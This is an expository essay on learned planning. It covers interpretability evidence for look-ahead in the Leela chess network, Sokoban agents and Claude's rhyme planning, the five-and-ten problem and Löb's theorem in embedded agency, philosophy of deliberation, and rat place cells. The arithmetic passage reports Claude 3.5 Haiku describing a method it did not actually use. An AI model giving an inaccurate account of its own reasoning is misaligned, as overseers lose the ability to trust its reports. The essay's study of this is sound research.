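An earlier search can't provide a response to something it didn't cover. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires at anything its camera registers as blue. Someone puts it in a room with a grey projector that displays a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, and it does the same each time it enters the room. A planner whose goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world might destroy the projector, but only if its world model included projectors. The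 chess networks handle new positions much better than the robot handles the hologram, presumably because new positions share so many regularities with old ones.

One programmer in the 2009 discussion could not recall ever writing code that collected possible steps, evaluated them and carried out the best. Instead, the programmer thought through the cases in advance and wrote a rule for each. When looking for dessert in the kitchen, however, the same person would go through the fridge and cupboards and consider what tasted best and what needed using up. The programmer concluded that code can work without considering alternatives only if its author can list in advance the possible actions and the differences that matter between situations.

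## Trained networks that turn out to look ahead

Training adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs are good, but no one lists the cases in advance or decides what procedure the network should use. A network with no search program around it might respond directly to the situation, as the cart's controller does, or it might have learned to work out what would follow from several moves. Both kinds of network could return the same moves, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell which kind it is.

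### Information a network holds and information it uses

As a network processes an input, it produces lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to use the activations to predict some fact, such as where a chess player will move next turn. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact.

This can mislead in two ways, and the cart shows both. Its controller reads the distance $x$ and returns the move $-0.618x$, without computing where the cart will be a second later. That position is always $0.382x$, so a probe that reads $x$ and learns to multiply by 0.382 will predict it perfectly, but the probe is what computes the prediction. If an engineer then adds a memory cell that stores $0.382x$ but connects it to nothing, the controller will contain the prediction without using it.

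Researchers can catch the first mistake by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network, or on the raw input, and checking whether that probe does nearly as well. To catch the second, they have to intervene. Overwriting the 0.618 changes how the cart moves, while overwriting the spare cell has no effect. In a neural network, researchers can delete activations, replace them with activations from another input, or add something to them. Damage almost anywhere can make a network worse, so they also need to show that similar changes elsewhere have less effect, or that the output changes in the particular way they predicted.

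### A knight sacrifice and the rook move behind it

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves for Leela, run without Leela's usual search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and chooses a move in one pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it stores about one square at a time.

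In one test position, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network returns only the knight move. If it looks ahead, information about h4 should help produce that move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept the about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version could not. For each one, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra piece, that affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then ran the full network on the original position, but replaced the activations for a single square in a single layer with those from the altered board.

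The square where the player's *next* move would end, like h4 in the example, mattered far more than most. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. There were 61 other squares, not counting the current move's destination and the square that differed on the altered board. Replacing the activations of the most sensitive of these in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

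The researchers also traced some of the routes the information takes. The network's *attention heads* copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copies it from the next move's destination to the current move's destination. Deleting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Blocking information from leaving the next move's destination through the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking it through the heads for other pieces had little effect.

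A probe predicted the next move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose its current one.

Jenner and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of search, because they tested only the winning line, and only in hard puzzles that the network solves. A network could follow the knight sacrifice through to checkmate and play it without examining any other move. Similarly, the ape in McCarthy's experiment could predict the path of the prize for one push of the lever.

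### Winning moves that Leela rejects

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on longer sequences of moves and on pairs of competing moves. Jenner and colleagues had looked as far as the third move, counting both players' moves. Cruz found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit.

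To test rival moves, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Interfering with the destination of one move consistently raised the odds of the other. Interfering with the destination of a move's follow-up also often raised the odds of the rival move. One would expect this second effect if the network compares consequences, because a move becomes less attractive when the follow-up that justifies it looks worse. The evidence is still limited because it comes from a few hundred near-ties and doesn't cover the thirty or so other legal moves in a typical position.

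Cruz also found that probes could predict the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but replacing the activations on those squares had no clear direct effect. The network may use the information indirectly, or it may hardly need it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in such puzzles.

Better evidence about rejected moves comes from puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would return if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", hard puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 87 per cent of them the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

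Sandmann and his co-authors then repeated the earlier tests on the winning lines that the network had dropped. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. In one position, deleting the single connection in layer 12 cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, although the network would have played a different move even without the deletion.

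So Leela computes some of the consequences of a move that it then doesn't return. I think this is the closest match yet to what Yudkowsky described, and nobody designed the network to do it. The match is imperfect because these consequences don't determine the choice. Later layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it lost 129 that it had solved.

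They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. That preference probably helps the network in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad. They tested only the winning line, so the network may have chosen the quiet move without computing what would follow it.

### Pushing boxes without a model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by model-free learning, which doesn't require it to predict the next state. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps activations for every square and carries them over to the next move.

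Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for each part separately.

They first trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as another possible answer. Each probe had just 160 parameters and read only the activations for the square in question, but it still did far better than probes that read the board itself.

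The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately. This suggests the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

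For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and confirmed that the network normally took the short one. They then used what the probes had learned to write "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. As a control, they made equally large changes using untrained probes. The table gives the share of levels in which the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

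| What the researchers redirected | Layer altered | Using trained probes | Using untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes gave erratic results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, and the advantage for boxes in layer 1 is modest. Still, the experiment shows that the network acts on the plan the probes read out. It is less informative about comparison, because the researchers erased the short route at every step, which left the network little to compare.

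### How a path grows, wins or disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. Its activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square. Most channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. The researchers could therefore read the plan without a probe.

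The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths. When they cleared what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain this difference, since clearing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

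In some levels, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. High activations appear next to the box and the target. Connections between neighbouring squares then spread these activations one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

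For a moment both routes are active, but on the box's square the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon shuts the other off. When the researchers deleted the connections that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active.

Paths that lead nowhere disappear in a different way, through negative activations that walls produce and that spread back along any path that runs into them. In one larger level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a fork, went straight on, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative activation travelled back to the fork and weakened the straight branch, which let the other branch grow until it reached the box's path. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network kept a path that went straight through it.

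Taufeeque and colleagues describe the spreading connections as part of a learned world model, because they encode where each push takes a box. A network trained without a world model can therefore still learn part of one. The network also represents routes it will reject, at least for a few steps.

The network usually picks the shorter route, but it doesn't seem to measure length. In one experiment, the researchers started it off with two half-drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. Normally a short route wins because its two ends meet sooner, whereas the planners and dynamic programs described earlier compare totals.

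The researchers found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a slight change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network take a different action, either by changing the channels that hold the player's movements or by using a probe for those movements. Changing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, and using the probe worked in 20.7 per cent. They say that earlier probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, as well as to those that carried it.

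### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, it sometimes looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. It could wait until the end, because a language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time.

Researchers gave a language model the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they built an approximate copy of it in which many of the working parts, called *features*, correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

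The findings from the copy were only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested them on the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token they tried. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. It usually changed the rest of the line to fit that word.

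The model therefore represents "habit" as an alternative that it doesn't write. But none of these experiments shows the model *evaluating* the two words by working out what line each would lead to and picking the better one. "Rabbit" might have had the stronger activation from the start. The next step resembles backward chaining on the road map. With "rabbit" as the destination, the model works back to a phrase that can lead there, and the "rabbit" features help to produce the word "like".

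Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

Other researchers have since followed this up with simpler methods in *What's the plan?* (2026). They wrote on the funding site Manifund that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. This understates Anthropic's evidence, which included a test on 25 poems, but work on other models was clearly needed. The researchers required evidence that information about the coming rhyme is present at the end of the first line and that it influences the words leading up to the rhyme. In many models, they could change the rhyme by altering activations,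 and the same technique could change the answer (for example, "whale") to a question. Rhyme planning is therefore probably not unique to one model, but steering a model towards a word still doesn't show that the model weighed that word against others.

### Many shallow circuits

A network that seems to look ahead might instead contain a huge number of small circuits, each only a few layers deep, that recognise familiar patterns and supply familiar responses. A chess network, for example, could learn to recognise the pattern of a knight fork and attack two pieces at once without working out what happens next. *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this view to language models. The essay also stresses how little information a single written token can carry from one pass through the model to the next. In the comments, the author estimated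 this at about ten bits and suspected that general-purpose search needs long chains of computation on a world model.

Anthropic's study contains good evidence for the view. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate that the total is near 92, and another as a lookup table for single digits, which gives a final 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

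The Leela results also partly fit the view. Jenner and colleagues found stronger effects when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved. Cruz found that one attention head matters more when checkmate is near and another when it isn't. A general search procedure wouldn't obviously need such specialised parts. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

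The argument about tokens is weaker. Commenters on the essay pointed out that a language model's attention heads can read activations from earlier tokens, so the written text isn't its only memory. In the rhyming poem, for example, the line break looks the same whatever the rhyme will be, yet changing the activations there changes how the next line ends.

Another commenter objected that shallow circuits can combine into almost any program, as simple logic gates do in a computer. I think this is the most important reply, because it means finding shallow circuits doesn't rule out search. In the Sokoban network, each connection does little more than extend a path by one square or suppress a rival direction. Repeated over several steps, these connections explore routes, drop the blocked ones and settle on one that works. *against llm reductionism* similarly objects to calling language models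 "just" lookup tables, because the phrase suggests that they can only repeat what they have memorised, which doesn't follow.

Unfamiliar problems can help distinguish between the two interpretations, because a list of stored answers should fail on them sooner than a general procedure would. The Sokoban network was trained only on 10-by-10 grids, and its final stage could handle only that size. With a small replacement for that stage, the network solved a 20-by-20 level but failed on larger versions because activations faded along the longer paths. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that maintain and extend the paths, it solved a 40-by-40 version. A list of answers for small boards could hardly have solved a level that large. Leela has not yet been given an equally demanding test, though Cruz suggests trying it on a version of chess with slightly different rules.

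## An agent that reasons about its own source code

Neither the Sokoban network's world model nor the route planner's map includes the system that uses it, so supposing a different route doesn't contradict anything in the model or map. An agent that can work out its own program's output faces the last of Salamon's puzzles about could/would/should algorithms, which was how to suppose that it takes an action it knows it won't take.

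### How to prove that ten dollars is worth nothing

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits the researcher Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the difficulty behind it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set it out with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program, $U$, returns 5 if the agent returns 5, and 10 if the agent returns 10. The agent's program, $A$, spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

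$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x)\ \wedge\ (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with $x$ greater than $y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

This looks safe, because the $5 bill isn't worth more than the $10 bill. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which applies to systems of axioms that can express facts about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. With $\Box P$ for "P is provable", the theorem is

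$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

In words, if the axioms prove that P is true provided it is provable, then they prove P. Now let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, it gets 5, and if the agent returns 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
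4. "The agent returns 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much from the two programs' code.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 4 follows from what "if" means in logic. "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. For an agent that takes the $5, both "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" are true.

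People don't ordinarily use "would" to express a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday and that nobody had ever heated. Read as material conditionals, "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true. In the ordinary sense, only the first is true. The agent needs conditionals in this ordinary sense, but it searches for proofs of material conditionals.

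*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives an example that makes the role of Löb's theorem easier to see. An agent kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make the conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent acts on it. The mistake is obvious here, because proving that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

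*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* challenges step 2 on the grounds that, even if P is provable, the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10 and stop there. This is a good objection if the agent acts on the first proof it finds, but it doesn't apply to the agent above, which ignores any proof that favours the $10. Benson-Tilsen (2014) makes a similar point in *UDT with Known Search Order*, that the argument works for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds only if the agent knows a good deal about the order in which it would find proofs.

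Demski and Garrabrant admit that building the agent this way is slightly cheating. If it treated both bills alike and looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10, since it is very easy to prove what each bill pays. But a universe program can compute the same payoffs in a more convoluted way. This makes the proofs of what each bill actually pays longer while the misleading proofs stay short, so the agent may find a misleading one first.

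The agent that takes the $5 considers two outputs and derives a consequence for each, as Yudkowsky says a decision algorithm must. It still does worse than a program that only returns 10. Representing counterfactual outputs can therefore lead an agent into a mistake it would not otherwise make, unless it computes the right kind of conditional. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to lose $5 like this. They use the problem to show that nobody has a full account of how an agent that can reason about itself should work out what would follow from its actions.

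### Acting against one's own predictions

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks each action for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't prove that the $10 is worthless by first proving that it won't take it.

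Benson-Tilsen studies an agent with an oracle that reports whether any given statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that, according to the oracle, provably follows from taking the action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

Suppose the agent's first question about the $5 bill is whether taking it pays 5, and its first question about the $10 bill is whether taking it pays 0. If there were a proof that the agent won't take the $10, the oracle would confirm the payoff of 0, and the agent would take the $5. So a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead asks first whether taking the $10 bill pays 10, the oracle confirms this and the agent takes it. The two cases have the same bills and axioms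 and differ only in the order of the questions.

Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent in this model is guaranteed to take the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, if and only if it first asks, for every action, about a payoff at least as high as any it could get. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent won't take some action would make that action look as good as possible instead of worthless.

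The drawback of this rule is that the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would necessarily keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities, because an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero might only end up assigning that action an infinitely small probability instead.

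The proof-based procedure of Soares and Fallenstein also starts from the best outcome. It works down the list, searching for a proof that some action leads to the current outcome, and returns the first action for which it finds one. This protects an agent that uses the procedure to make its own choice, but not one that uses it to judge someone else's. For example, a program might be allowed to return *High*, *Medium* or *Low*, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always return *Low*. When the procedure is used to find the program's best action, it may check *Medium* before *High*. It can prove that the program doesn't return *Medium*, so it can also prove that "if it returns *Medium*, the outcome is 3", and it wrongly gives *Medium* as the best action.

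*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a subtler way that a valid proof can mislead. An agent chooses between two actions. The first always pays 5, and the second pays 10 if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The agent takes the second action only if the axioms prove that it pays 10. But a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent would take the second action only if the axioms were inconsistent. The axioms therefore prove that if the agent takes the second action, it gets nothing. The agent takes the first action and gets 5, even though the axioms are consistent and the second action would have paid 10.

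*Troll Bridge* presents a similar argument as a story. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason". The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it rejects crossing because crossing would be evidence of its own insanity.

### Uncertainty and occasional experiments

Many agents use conditional probabilities instead of proofs. To evaluate the $10 bill, such an agent calculates the probability of each payoff given that it takes the bill:

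$$P(\text{payoff} \mid \text{take \$10}) = \frac{P(\text{payoff and take \$10})}{P(\text{take \$10})}$$

If it is certain that it will take the $5, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

If the agent stays slightly uncertain about which action it will take, the formula gives an answer, but that answer may still be unreasonable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will almost certainly take a worse action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay a lot for a reset. The best action may therefore look worse than the one it was going to take.

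The agent could get better information by occasionally trying each action, at moments it can't predict. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. It should work well when the agent is choosing between two bills on a table. But as Garrabrant pointed out in a discussion under *Decision Theory* (2018), some experiments are irreversible, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try switching itself off.

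An action may also have different results as a rare experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an extremely good judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might go well for the guard, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but someone who steals habitually won't get the job.

### Where to cut the causal model

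Surgery on a causal model avoids the five-and-ten problem. The agent sets "bill taken" to $10, whatever its own code would return, and calculates a payoff of 10. This is enough whenever nothing else depends on how the agent decides.

It is less clear what to set when something else depends on how the agent decides, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. In a follow-up post, *Decision theory*, Salamon gives three possibilities: the agent can set its action, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the abstract algorithm it runs.

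The difference between the last two shows up in the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the table, the other player runs the same algorithm as the agent but cannot examine it.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma against the same algorithm |
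|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes only the opaque box | Defects |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes only the opaque box | Cooperates |

An agent that sets only its action treats the other player's move as fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $2p + 1$, so the agent defects. The other player reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. An agent that sets its innards changes what a predictor sees when it scans them, but this has no effect on a player who can't scan them. An agent that sets its algorithm's output changes the result wherever that algorithm runs. Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational even against an exact copy, since neither player's move causes the other's.

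In every version, someone has to draw the causal model before the agent can use it. A real machine consists of many transistors, and no single transistor corresponds to its "action". Soares and Fallenstein mention a machine that might overheat when an action takes a lot of computation. A model that treats the action as a single node could easily omit the overheating.

Setting the algorithm's output is harder still, as they found when they tried to formalise it with a graph. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, perhaps in an unfamiliar programming language. It would also have to know how a change in its output affects programs that are only partly like it, such as an opponent that copies it 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. They didn't find a general rule for this. A commenter on Salamon's post was more dismissive, comparing the abstract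 algorithm to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought explained burning.

### Different code, or less knowledge of it

Jessica Taylor suggested that an agent imagining a different action should also imagine having different code. She describes a robot that reads its source code, "A", takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Code A returns X in that situation, so a robot that took Y would have had some other code, "B", and would have read B instead. On this view, the robot never has to imagine a program returning an output that it doesn't return. The misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem also fails, because the agent no longer assumes that it would have the same code if it took the $10.

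Taylor calls this *policy-dependent source code*. Oddly, what the robot read then depends on what it did afterwards. The supposition also implies that the programmers wrote B instead of A.

A critic in the comments thought that these imagined worlds could mislead the agent by differing from the real one. Suppose the agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always yielded 10. Only a peculiar program would then go right, and the worlds that contain such programs might be peculiar too. Perhaps going right usually yields 100 in them. The agent would then go right because of rewards that exist only in worlds unlike its own. Taylor replied that it is at least as strange to suppose that a program known to pick the best option picks a worse one. That is a reasonable defence of her starting point, but it leaves open which alternative program the agent should imagine, and she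 acknowledged that the theory was unfinished.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent forget some of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent keeps only the information that it takes the $5 with some probability $p$ and the $10 otherwise. Every value of $p$ is consistent with what it still knows, and it can see that $p = 0$ pays best. The essay describes the chicken rule as a way for the agent to act as though it had forgotten. The proposal fits List's view that a deterministic agent has several options only under a description that leaves out some detail. Deciding what to leave out is the hard part, and the essay offers only an informal guide.

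In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals. Counterfactuals and conditionals could then agree in every real situation but differ in hypothetical ones such as the troll's bridge. He thought this would deal with the known problems, but had not yet built an agent that works this way.

### Must a chooser be ignorant of its choice?

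Several of these repairs keep the agent from knowing what it will do, which may suggest that an agent can choose only if it doesn't already know which action it will take. In the 2009 discussion of Salamon's question, Tim Tyler argued that an agent calculates the results of various actions because it doesn't know which one it will take. If it knew, he wrote, it would just take that action.

Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the agent must not yet know which action is *best*. If an agent does whatever it knows it will do, someone can tell it "I know you'll shoot yourself", and it will. Another commenter compared this to a calculator that answers 2 + 2 with "whatever I output for 2 + 2", which would make any answer correct. Tyler protested that agents needn't believe what people tell them and that he had never proposed prediction as a way of choosing. That is fair, but Yudkowsky's version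 is still more accurate, because someone who always orders red wine may know what they will order and still compare it with the white.

Demski similarly pointed out that someone who knows they will take the $10 bill may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5 bill. This does no harm, because they take the $10 anyway. The formal agent's absurd prediction does harm because it is about the better bill.

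Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, asks what people must assume about their options when they deliberate. His example is a man who comes to a fork in a path and stops to think. Philosophers such as Peter van Inwagen hold that the man must believe nothing has yet determined which way he will go. On their view, a determinist who deliberates contradicts himself.

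Kapitan replies that this confuses *not believing* that something is determined with *believing* that it isn't. A determinist thinks that whichever path he takes is already determined, but he needn't believe this of the left path or of the right path in particular. According to Kapitan, the man treats a path as open if he assumes that he would take it if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will take it.

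The condition about choosing isn't enough. Nadia could eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she doesn't regard it as an open option because she believes her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will keep her from choosing it. The condition about beliefs also needs careful wording, because people forget things. Mr Hawkins decides at ten o'clock to take his son bowling at three. At two, he has forgotten this and wonders whether to play golf instead. One of his beliefs settles the matter, but he can still deliberate because he doesn't have it in mind.

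This account works well for people, but it seems to exclude an agent that knows it has its own complete, deterministic source code. Such an agent knows that its information determines what it will do, even before it has worked out what that is. It can still compare the two bills, and Yudkowsky's condition allows for this because the agent may not yet know which bill is better.

### Odds on one's own decision

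Philosophers also disagree about whether someone deliberating can assign probabilities to their own choices, such as a 70 per cent chance that they will choose the red wine. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue against such probabilities, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend them.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses a bet to argue that an agent should not assign probabilities to her options while she deliberates. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She can buy the bet at any price below $10, order red, and come out ahead. If the price she will pay measures how probable she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain that she will order red. White is then no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi wants principles of rational choice that sometimes rule out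 an available option, so he rejects such probabilities as useless for deciding, though he doesn't claim that assigning them is incoherent.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose paper *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) prompted Levi's, objected that someone may be willing to order red and bet on it together without being willing to take the bet by itself. Levi answered that the diner controls both, so she has no reason to consider the bet by itself. But then the bet gives her a new reason to order red, which makes it a poor measure of what she believed beforehand. Levi's argument is stronger against measuring these probabilities with bets than against having them.

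Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives several reasons to think that people assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. Someone might spend weeks choosing between job offers from two universities. If one dean raises the salary by $10,000, they would naturally think they had become more likely to accept that offer, although they are still deciding. Ruling out such probabilities would also rule out probabilities for some other events. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

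Liu and Price defend Levi's side by appealing to what philosophers call the transparency of mental states. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it is raining normally thinks about the weather, not about themselves. Similarly, a diner who wonders what she will order normally answers by deciding what to order. This describes the usual case well, but it doesn't rule out that a regular customer could also predict her order from the hundred earlier dinners she remembers.

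In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the weaker claim that it isn't *always* possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. An agent that does the opposite of any prediction it hears shows how this could happen. Nobody can tell it a correct prediction, but someone may be able to make one without telling it.

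Assigning a probability to its own action can harm a program, depending on how it uses the number. The program can assign a 99 per cent probability to taking the $10 and still compare the bills by their payoffs. But if it is certain not to take an action, that action has probability zero, and the program can't divide by zero to calculate a conditional probability. Hájek has long argued that conditional probability shouldn't be defined by this division. If he is right, an agent that is certain to take the $5 could still hold that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10.

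## Rats at a fork and monkeys choosing between two reaches

Researchers can record the activity of a rat's brain cells while it decides which way to go. A rat that comes to a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way, then the other, before it sets off. Psychologists in the 1930s called this *vicarious trial and error*. Redish's *Vicarious trial and error* (2016) explains that the name implied the rat was thinking about the future.

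*The hippocampus and exploration* summarises three phases that the psychologist Edward Tolman described in the development of this behaviour. Rats that are new to a task choose at random, without looking back and forth. They then look back and forth often while their choices improve, and stop once they almost always choose correctly. If this looking accompanies a comparison of the options, rats compare them during only part of their training. But the head movements alone are poor evidence of comparison, because a rat might just be checking what it can see down each arm.

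### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

The *hippocampus*, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, such as the fork or the middle of the left arm. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can use Bayes' rule to work back from the firing to a position:

$$P(\text{position} \mid \text{firing}) = \frac{P(\text{firing} \mid \text{position})\,P(\text{position})}{P(\text{firing})}$$

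Suppose a cell is five times as likely to fire when the rat is in the left arm as when it is at the fork. If the two positions seemed equally likely beforehand, a spike from this cell makes the left arm five times as likely as the fork. Combining spikes from many cells usually gives an estimate close to the rat's actual position. When the estimate is off, a few stray spikes may be the cause. But stray spikes are a bad explanation if many cells fire together, in the order they would if the rat were running down the left arm.

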